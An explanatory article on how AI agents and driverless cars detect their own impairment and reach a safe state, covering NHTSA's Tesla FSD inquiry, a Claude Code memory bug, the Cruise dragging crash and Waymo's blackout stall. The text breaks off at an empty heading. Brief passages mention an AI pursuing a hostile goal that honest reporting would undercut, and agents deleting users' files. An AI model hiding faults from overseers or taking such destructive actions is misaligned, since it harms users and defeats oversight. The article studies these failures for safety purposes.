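# Can AI systems notice their own impairment mid-task and stop safely?

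## What does it mean to notice one's own impairment and stop safely?

An AI system that works on a task for minutes or hours can lose part of its ability along the way. Low sun may blind a camera, a program the system relies on may start returning wrong figures, or its saved notes may vanish. An *impairment* is a fault or corruption in a system's perception, memory, context, tools or internal processing that arises or takes effect during the task. The system needs to detect that something is wrong and respond by slowing down, handing over or stopping without causing harm, but it may be able to do only one of these.

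Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to see the road and needs a human driver to supervise it. Tesla's cars also have a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry in March, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The second stage covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

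The software case involves Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and edits code. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce computing costs. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude Code kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Users complained, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, which it fixed on 10 April.

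### What counts as an impairment

A hard task is different from an impairment. A junction with confusing lane markings is hard even for a car whose sensors work, and more time or a better model may solve it. An impaired system that tries harder is still working with bad information. The distinction is not always clear, though. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter to Tesla, limits "reduced visibility conditions" to those the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, since wipers and headlights deal with them. Glare that the car cannot clear removes part of the information from its cameras, so it counts as an impairment even if no component has broken.

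Not every serious error is an impairment. In September 2026 a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had asked for work on a separate copy, which contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the live files. During a clean-up, the agent took them for ordinary folders and followed them. On this account, the agent had not received false information or lost anything from its memory. It failed to check something it could have checked, which makes this an ordinary mistake.

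An agent's own explanation does not always settle which of the two has happened. An agent that deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes blamed "my own carelessness" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). This is a *self-diagnosis*, a system's own judgement, during or after a task, that it is or was impaired, and in what way. Here the agent judged that the fault lay only in its own conduct. A self-diagnosis can be wrong, like any other output.

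A hostile goal is a third thing to keep separate, because a system with intact sensors, memory and tools may still pursue an end that its operators would reject. A search for faults would then find nothing, and an honest report would work against the system's goal. But if an attacker plants false content in an agent's notes, the agent is impaired, whatever the attacker's motive. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, classifies an attack as a malicious external fault.

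### How a language model agent works

A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it one small piece at a time. A *language model agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Ordinary software outside the model, often called the harness, runs this loop of calls and results.

At each step the harness assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model can read at that point: its instructions, the user's request, earlier tool results and the model's own earlier output. The model usually starts by writing out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. It then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file, run a search or send a payment. If it writes a tool call, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context,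 and the next step begins.

Between steps, the model has only what the harness sends back to it, which is why the Claude Code bug did so much damage. Anthropic normally keeps the earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can read, at every turn, why it made its previous edits and tool calls. When the harness dropped that text, Claude could no longer see those reasons. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the fault lay in the harness, not the models, but a user deals with an agent made up of both, and that agent was impaired.

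A context has a maximum length, so agents on long jobs often also keep a saved memory, which consists of notes in a file or database that they can read later, perhaps in another session. *Memory poisoning* means planting false or hostile content in those notes. A *prefill* is text that someone with control over the context writes at the start of the model's reply or reasoning, as if the model had written it, for the model to continue.

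A neural network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. They determine what the model writes next but never appear in the context. Researchers with access to the network can read the activations and change them mid-task, which disturbs the model's processing without changing the input.

### From fault to safe state

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the error reaches the outside and the system no longer delivers the service it should. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. The faulty code in Claude Code had no effect until a session had been idle for over an hour. It then caused an error, the missing reasoning, which led to the failures users saw, repetitions and odd tool choices. An error is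 "latent" until a signal indicates its presence.

Stopping safely requires a longer chain of steps. A fault occurs and leaves some trace, a check detects the trace, a diagnosis identifies what is wrong and triggers a response, and the response ends in a safe state. Suppose an agent pays a company's foreign invoices, and the tool that supplies exchange rates loses its connection and keeps repeating an old rate. Any step after that fault can fail even if the others work.

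| Link | When it holds | How it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The tool attaches a date to the rate, and the date is three weeks old | The tool returns a bare, plausible number that looks the same as on any other day |
| Detection | The agent compares the date with today's | The date is in the context, but the agent never compares it |
| Diagnosis | The agent traces the wrong totals to the rate tool | The agent sees that the totals are off, blames the suppliers and "corrects" their invoices |
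| Response | The agent makes no further payments | The agent writes that the rate is out of date and goes on paying |
| Safe state | Every invoice is either paid and recorded or untouched, and a person knows why work stopped | The agent halts after sending a payment and before recording it, so the next run pays twice |

The agent that mentioned the old rate and kept paying would get full marks on a test that checked only whether it mentioned the rate.

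### Misses, false alarms and delay

A check can *miss* an impairment that is present or raise a *false alarm* when there is none. Most checks produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. When impairments are rare, even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. If one step in a thousand is impaired, and a check catches 99% of impaired steps but also flags 1% of healthy ones, then a thousand steps yield about one real alarm and ten false ones. A needless stop can itself do harm, and people learn to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong.

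A system must also notice its impairment early enough to act. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to break the reaction to poor visibility into intervals: from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision whether to stay engaged, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. If recognition and alert together take two seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels more than 50 metres before the driver begins to react. The agent that deleted the developer's files got through about 470 of them a second on average, and admitted the error only after it had finished. Detection that late can help with repair but doesn't prevent any of the damage. Unlike a car at speed, though, an agent can usually pause before a step it cannot undo.

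### Ways to fail

The right response depends on whether the system can reach a harmless state. A *fail-safe* system is one whose failures, to an acceptable extent, have only minor consequences. In practice, this often means that a fault puts the system into a harmless state, as when a machine tool cuts its own power. Switching off is not harmless for a car in moving traffic. Schmid (2021), in a Stuttgart thesis on highly automated driving, argued that a control system that goes silent has not reached a safe state, so the vehicle has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that it must keep working after a fault, which requires spare components. According to Schorn (2021), in a thesis from Vienna, these systems must keep working long enough to hand control to a human driver or bring the vehicle to safety themselves, and designers have to weigh the added redundancy against its cost.

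*Graceful degradation* means reducing speed, scope or authority in steps as a system loses abilities, instead of carrying on as before, switching off or failing abruptly. For example, a self-driving car might slow down and stay out of the fast lane, and an AI agent might keep reading files but stop changing them.

Road vehicles have their own terms for this. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driving, which leaves out FSD in its supervised form. Its *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. When it cannot continue, it carries out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, the driving actions that lead to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. (United Nations rules of 2026 speak of a "mitigated risk condition".)

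Spacecraft are an older example. Juno, a NASA probe orbiting Jupiter, is designed to enter "safe mode" whenever its computer detects unexpected conditions, according to *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* (2016) from JPL, the laboratory that manages the mission. On 4 April 2025 Juno entered safe mode twice during a single pass of the planet, probably because of radiation. Each time, according to JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), it rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna towards Earth. It lost the remaining observations from that pass. Juno had entered safe mode unexpectedly four times since 2016 and recovered fully every time.

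This is easier for Juno than for most AI systems because its computer only has to detect that something is wrong, and engineers on Earth can spend days finding the cause. An orbiting probe also stays on its path without steering. The four recoveries show that the response works once it is triggered, but they cannot show how often the computer misses a problem.

### When the judge shares the fault

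Self-diagnosis can fail because a fault may also damage the part of the system that does the diagnosing. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables both a system and the check meant to catch it. Avižienis and colleagues note that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanisms in use cannot tell apart. For example, two thermometers with the same defect will give the same wrong reading, so comparing them will not reveal the defect.

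In the Tesla crashes, the same fault seems to have impaired both the driving and the system's ability to notice the problem. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system also either failed to detect that its vision was poor or warned the driver too late. This would be expected if the warning software judges visibility from the same degraded images, but NHTSA has not established the cause and has asked Tesla how the software recognises an obscured view. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes first identified. The overlap is clearer with Claude Code, because the bug removed the record of earlier reasoning that the model would have needed to notice that its later steps no longer fitted its plan.

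A fault can impair a system's ability to notice the fault, but it doesn't always do so. Judging that a picture is almost entirely white takes much less ability than driving through traffic, so a fault that ruins the driving may leave the simpler judgement intact. An agent that has lost track of its reasons can still notice edits it can't explain. How much of the ability to notice a fault survives depends on the fault, and only experiments can show how much.

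### Three places for a check

A check for impairment can run inside the model, beside it or outside it. In an inside check, the model itself judges whether something is wrong, for example by writing in its chain of thought that a tool result looks wrong, or by answering when someone asks whether its memory seems complete. This kind of check has access to the most information about the task, but it is also the most vulnerable to the faults it is meant to detect, because they can impair the model's judgment too.

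A *runtime monitor* is a component alongside the model that watches the running system and raises an alarm or hands over control when a check fails. It might compare two sensors, test whether a tool's output falls within a plausible range, or read the model's activations. Monitors are often used for *out-of-distribution detection*, which means deciding whether an input is unlike the model's training data. Some detection methods compute their score from the model's own outputs or activations, so they share some of the model's weaknesses even when separate code raises the alarm.

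Outside observers are people and systems that see the work from further away, such as the user, a remote support centre or the company that runs the service. They usually become involved through *escalation*, which means handing a task or decision to a human because the agent should not continue alone. They can also step in without being asked, as Claude Code's users did.

A check that is further from a fault is better protected from it but has less information about it. The Claude Code bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's everyday use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change with access to the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

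## How does a driverless car detect a failure and bring itself to a stop?

Standards and laws for driverless cars cover much of the sequence from fault to safe state, but they specify the stop in far more detail than the detection that should trigger it. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sets minimum requirements for the minimal risk manoeuvre from beginning to end. It leaves out how a car detects a failure of its automated driving system (ADS) and how it decides to begin the manoeuvre, because so many cases can lead to the manoeuvre and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Manufacturers therefore have to work out much of the earlier part of the sequence themselves.

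### Checks on the car's own parts

A car tests most of its parts by comparing what they do with what they should do. Sensors send data at a known rate, so the software can detect when a camera stops sending images or keeps repeating the same one. It can also compare sensors with one another. If the radar tracks a lorry 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, though the comparison does not show which. Computers get a simpler test, in which a separate timer, called a watchdog, raises an alarm if the computer does not send it a signal at short intervals. Some processors also do every calculation twice and compare the results.

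The car can check its brakes and steering by measuring how it responds to commands. If it requests a deceleration of 3 m/s² and its motion sensors record half of that, either the brakes are weak or the road is slippery, and in both cases it needs more room to stop. To estimate the car's position (localisation), the software usually combines satellite positioning, wheel and motion sensors, and a stored map matched against the sensors' view. If the position estimates from these sources differ by a couple of metres, the car can no longer reliably tell which lane it is in.

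Checks like these find broken parts, but a car can be impaired even when every part works. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from those that arise without any system fault, such as when fog or low sun causes a missed detection. The Tesla crashes seem to involve the second kind. Detecting these hazards requires judging the image itself, which is one reason designers add separate monitors.

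### Checks on the surroundings

The car must also check that it is still inside its operational design domain. It needs a way to measure each limit: a map for the type of road, a clock for the time of day, and a rain sensor or the cameras for the weather. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes another standard, ISO 34503, under which a car that reaches the border of its domain should either begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive.

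Borders of this kind produce false alarms. A car whose satellite position jumps by 20 metres for a second may seem to have left the car park it is approved for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added detailed rules on automated valet parking, lets a car continue at once, without entering a minimal risk condition, if it only appeared to leave its domain and then confirms that it is inside. The rule makes sense at parking speed, where a car covers little ground during a short wait for confirmation, but on a motorway it would travel about 30 metres in a second.

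### The decision to fall back

A driverless car doesn't have to stop for every failure. Under the 2022 EU regulation, a vehicle with a failed component can be in normal or emergency operation, depending on whether it still meets the minimum safety level. The regulation also defines a "control strategy", its term for graceful degradation, which may include a temporary cap on speed, help from a remote operator or a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a British paper of September 2026 lists the events that can lead to a stop: collisions, faults, a remote command to shut down, leaving the domain, and a human who fails to take over.

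Who has to act depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines these levels from 0 to 5. An automated driving system (ADS) exists only at Levels 3, 4 and 5.

At Level 3, the car drives itself within its domain, but a "fallback-ready user" must be available. This person need not watch the road. When the system issues a request to intervene, the user takes over and either drives on or brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The user also helps detect failures, because J3016 expects them to respond without any request to an evident mechanical failure, such as a broken steering rod that makes the car pull to one side.

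A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself and reaches the minimal risk condition without relying on anyone in the car. A Level 5 system must do the same. It can drive in any conditions in which a human reasonably could, so it rarely has to stop because of where it is, but its parts can still fail.

The division between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp than this suggests. The 2021 edition of J3016 acknowledged that a Level 3 system may perform some automated fallback, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. This is useful because the user may be asleep. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car should abandon the handover and stop if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. They also proposed letting the ADS take back full control from a person who is not controlling the car safely. A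 Level 3 car that can do this needs much of the equipment of a Level 4 car.

### Choosing a way to stop

The state diagram in ISO 23793-1 starts with the automated driving system active. The minimal risk manoeuvre then brings the car to the minimal risk condition, which is followed by states for "sustained standstill management" and manual driving. ISO divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder, and allows the type to change during the manoeuvre. Its detailed requirements cover only the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop.

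| Manoeuvre | What has to work | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes, plus whatever forward sensing is left to avoid a collision | Straight ahead, which on a bend may be outside the lane |
| In-lane stop | The above, plus steering and a way to follow the lane | In a lane that other traffic is using |
| Shoulder stop | The above, plus side and rear sensing and a way to find a free stretch of shoulder | Beside the traffic |

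A straight stop needs the least perception because the car doesn't have to know where the lane goes. But on a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car that brakes in a straight line over 96 metres ends up about 4.6 metres to the side of its original path, more than the width of a typical lane. An in-lane stop avoids this as long as the car can see the markings or knows its position precisely.

To pull over, the car must also monitor the road beside and behind it. Suppose it has slowed to 60 km/h and needs to move into a lane where a lorry is approaching from behind at 90 km/h. During a five-second lane change, the gap between them shrinks by more than 40 metres, so the car has to detect the lorry from well beyond that distance. It also has to confirm that there is a shoulder, that it is wide enough and that no broken-down vehicle is blocking it.

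The right way to stop therefore depends on the fault. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry for *minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might steer to the hard shoulder, brake gently and turn on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) might halt immediately. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a car has a suitable one for each kind of degradation.

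A badly impaired car has the fewest options, and those tend to leave it in a worse place. For example, it might stop in the middle lane because it can no longer see the empty shoulder. Whether it has then reached its "minimal risk condition" depends on which of two meanings the term is given, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its surroundings, its mechanics and its automated driving system (ADS), so the stop in the middle lane counts. The "expected" condition ignores the limits of the ADS, so the same stop does not count. J3016 defines the term in the attainable sense, but people often use it in the expected sense, and J3016 itself sometimes does too.

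### A lost sensor at 100 km/h

Suppose the main forward lidar fails on a Level 4 car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) in the middle lane of a motorway. The lidar normally delivers ten scans a second, and the software treats it as lost after three missing scans, or 0.3 seconds. If the software then takes 0.7 seconds to choose a response, the car travels about 28 metres before it starts to brake.

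A car travelling at speed *v* with a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). A deceleration of 4 m/s² is firm, but only about half of what good brakes achieve on a dry road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft amendment to the UN's global technical regulation also gives this figure as the threshold in its entry on fallback. At that rate, the car needs 27.8²/8, or about 96 metres, and just under seven seconds to stop from 27.8 m/s. Including the delay, it stops 124 metres from the point where the lidar failed. At a gentler 2 m/s², which gives drivers behind more time to react, the total is 221 metres.

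What happens next depends on the remaining sensors. If the cameras and radar detect objects reliably to 150 metres, the car can still stop for a stationary object in its path, so it has time to slow, check the lane beside it and move to the shoulder. If they detect objects reliably only to 60 metres, the car is going too fast to stop within that range. With the same one-second delay and the same braking, it can stop within 60 metres only from about 66 km/h or less, and it needs 2.4 seconds of braking to get down to that speed. Until then, it relies on what the lidar last recorded of the road ahead.

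Below 66 km/h the car again has room to stop for stationary objects, so a full stop in the middle lane may no longer be the safest choice. If the side and rear sensors work, the car can move over in stages. If they have also failed, its only option may be to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

### Spare brakes, steering, power and computers

All of this assumes that the brakes and steering still work. In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup if the electronics fail, because the pedal can usually still push fluid to the brakes and the steering wheel can still turn the front wheels. A car without a driver needs backup electronic controls for both the brakes and the steering.

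Commonly, two units can each build up hydraulic pressure for braking, an electric brake booster and the stability-control unit, with the electric parking brake as a last resort. The steering motor can have two sets of windings, each with its own electronics, so that it still provides some steering force if one set fails. Each half needs its own power supply, and a fast switch has to isolate a short circuit before it pulls down the voltage in the working half. A second computer, often a smaller one, can store a recent plan for stopping and carry it out if the main computer stops responding. It needs at least a few sensors of its own to detect what is around the car as it brakes.

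*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places fail-degraded designs between fail-safe and fail-operational ones. Fail-degraded designs keep driving within tighter limits, for instance to reach the shoulder. The paper reserves "fail-operational" for designs that keep full performance through duplicated or diverse components. ISO 26262, the established safety standard, rates how well a driver could control a hazard, and the paper proposes adding a four-step rating for the robustness of the car's own fallback. For a safe stop, the backup can be weaker than the original, which keeps the cost down, but it has to work when needed.

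Whether a car can stop safely on a backup brake depends heavily on detecting failures, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of two independent brake units fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If the first fails while the second is known to be working, and the car needs ten seconds to stop, the chance that the second fails in that time is about one in 3.6 million. But if the second unit has been in service for 1,000 hours and the car has never tested it, the chance that it has already failed is nearly one in ten. The calculation also assumes that the units fail independently. A software bug present in both would be a common-cause failure, which adding more copies of the same unit would not remove.

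### Standstill and recovery

Draft UN guidance expects the car to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The parking brake holds the car mechanically even if power or hydraulic pressure is lost.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how cars leave a minimal risk condition, warns that a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, and recommends ending it as quickly as possible. The study rates the risk on the hard shoulder as slightly above the acceptable threshold, which gives a remote operator some time to decide what to do. One option is to move the car a little further to a better place. This is harder after some faults than others, and the study works through a failure of the internal power supply as its example.

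After a minimal risk manoeuvre, EU law lets an operator in the car or at a remote centre ask the car to move to a nearby preferable spot at no more than 6 km/h. The operator is not allowed to drive, so the automated driving system has to do it with whatever performance it has left. Moving 200 metres at that speed takes two minutes, during which an impaired system is controlling the car. The low speed makes this tolerable, because a car braking at 4 m/s² from 6 km/h stops in about 35 centimetres once the brakes take hold.

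### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of a global regulation into its own law, and to explain why in writing if it decides it cannot.

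Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. GlobalAutoRegs lists 28 January 2027 as the scheduled date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected entry into force as about a month away, which was too early for this regulation.

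Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's own processes and evidence than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must run a safety management system, present a "safety case" (a documented argument that the ADS is safe in its domain) and monitor the vehicles in service. The safety case must cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, welcomed this structure but objected that the benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", means little without objective criteria. It also warned that a safety case without independent review could become a documentation exercise.

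The rules on fallback set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how, or exactly where it should end up. The draft guidance gives examples such as stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot. In April 2026 SAE International proposed wording to make clear that, after leaving their domain, features with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Days later, experts recommended dropping an explanation of how fallback might differ between the two kinds of feature, because the group had not fully explored it. The guidance may be adopted in March 2027.

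The drafters replaced the phrase "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", but the amendment gives no reason for the change. There had been unease about the wording before. In 2020 a UN expert group chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solution, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). "Mitigated" is weaker still, since it implies only that the stop has reduced the risk. This is consistent with the teleoperation paper, which cites earlier work by Stolte and colleagues to argue that a car is not in a safe state if the remaining risk is above the accepted threshold, even if it is in a minimal risk condition.

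The EU's rules are narrower and more exact. The 2022 regulation keeps the term "minimal risk condition" and covers vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated parking. The 2026 amendment allows valet parking systems in unlimited numbers, whereas the EU had previously capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type per year. The amendment limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to go directly to a minimal risk condition when they recognise damage or misuse. They may leave that condition when a person switches to manual mode and drives. Exact rules are easier to set for a car park, where a car braking from 30 km/h at 4 m/s² stops in under nine metres.

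China's rules on where a car should stop go further than the UN's. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 car to try to stop at the roadside, and to stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, and the automated driving system may not be reactivated until someone restarts the powertrain.

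### When a bad stop counts as a failure

The UN rules require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant events within a short period and report wider trends periodically. One reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. In April 2026 SAE International proposed a revised text for this item. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), its reason was that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location, so manufacturers do not have to report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place. They also would not have to report a successful stop that is followed by a conflict with other traffic.

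This reading of the text is hard to fault, but it means a car stopped across a live lane could count as a success under this item, much as the car in the middle lane satisfies the attainable standard. Other duties might still require the stop to be reported. For example, draft guidance on unreasonable risks covers degradations that exceed what is acceptable and affect the car's ability to drive within its domain (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

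The summaries of the June amendments and the November guidance do not mention SAE's wording, so it is unclear what happened to it. In September, the British paper still listed as unresolved how to define the condition, how to assess its risks and what must be reported after a stop. Consumer Reports had suggested a broader approach for the United States in February. Incident reports there would state whether the car had left its domain, whether a relevant system had failed and whether the car had begun a fallback. They would also include the miles driven, so that regulators could calculate rates.

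## What has gone wrong when driverless cars stopped, or failed to?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the car, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to look for the technical cause. Investigators have documented this failed fallback almost second by second.

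### A collision classified as the wrong kind

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. The Cruise car, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan, and both set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

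| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What the car sensed or concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider one | Kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | A camera recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian | Held its speed |
| −0.8 | The pedestrian entered its lane 6.6 metres ahead, while its tracking of her came and went | Sped up slightly |
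| −0.25 | Something it could not identify was occupying the lane | Sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and the software classified this as a side impact | Ran over her with one wheel and stopped within 1.8 seconds |
| 1.83 | It was no longer tracking the pedestrian, who was under the car | Pulled forward, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip showed that the car was not moving normally | Slowed, and came to rest at 8.8 seconds |

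The car registered the impact but misclassified it as a side impact. The classification depended on where the software had last tracked nearby objects, and the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the side-impact label led the car to pull over. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported from Exponent's findings that the car could have made an emergency stop where it was. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

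The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistants connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over, so nobody had a chance to overrule the diagnosis. The car had evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

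A cruder check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was holding the car back, which made its left front wheel spin, and about two seconds later the software entered a degraded mode that gradually stops the car. The car dragged her about 6 metres and might otherwise have continued for up to 30. The software didn't need to identify why the wheel was slipping, and never did, because stopping is a reasonable response to almost anything that makes a wheel slip at low speed. The collision software had a harder task because it had to choose between staying put and driving on, and misidentifying the type of impact led to the wrong choice.

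Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the case belongs with the hazards that EU law separates from malfunctions.

Accounts differ on how much the car could have foreseen. Exponent concluded that it could not have predicted the accident, Carrier Management reported, and Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic". Koopman objects that the car had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and that, by Exponent's own analysis, it would have avoided contact entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The car's actions after the impact are less disputed. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

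Both reports warrant some caution, because Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) pointed out, and Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places. Koopman recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The misdiagnosis damages Cruise, so there is little reason to doubt it. The conclusion that nobody could have expected the car to do better before the impact is more open to question.

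California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's summary of the order, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after it happened. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because, in its description of the defect quoted by NHTSA, the collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary. Koopman would go further and have a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. He suspects that Cruise made its cars quick to clear the road because it had been criticized for robotaxis stranded in traffic. The two reports don't confirm this, but Cruise did face such criticism, and in August 2023 a line of its stationary cars clogged streets in the city's North Beach district.

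### A blackout and a queue for help

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had the opposite problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars at darkened traffic lights. Some stopped abruptly before the junction with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of it, where drivers had to swerve around them.

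Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes request human confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed answers added to the congestion.

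Waymo's account mentions no fault in the cars. They recognised that the lights were off and, when unsure, they asked for help, which is what a cautious system should do. The weak link was the supply of help. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they clear 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 30 a minute the queue grows by ten every minute, and after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting, the last of them for another five minutes. (These numbers are invented. Waymo gives neither the number of cars that stopped nor how long they waited.)

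Escalation of this kind works when problems are rare and unconnected, but the blackout gave much of the fleet the same problem at once. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might mean freeing particular cars first. That may be difficult for an operator whose remote assistance treats each car as independent.

As the outage went on, Waymo suspended its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

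After the software change, cars send fewer requests for help and make more decisions without it. Whether this is safe depends on how often the people answering had disagreed with what the car was about to do, which Waymo's account does not give. If they nearly always agreed, the requests were delaying traffic for little benefit. The change also applies only to power cuts, so an earthquake or a large protest could still cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

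### Cars in closed freeway lanes

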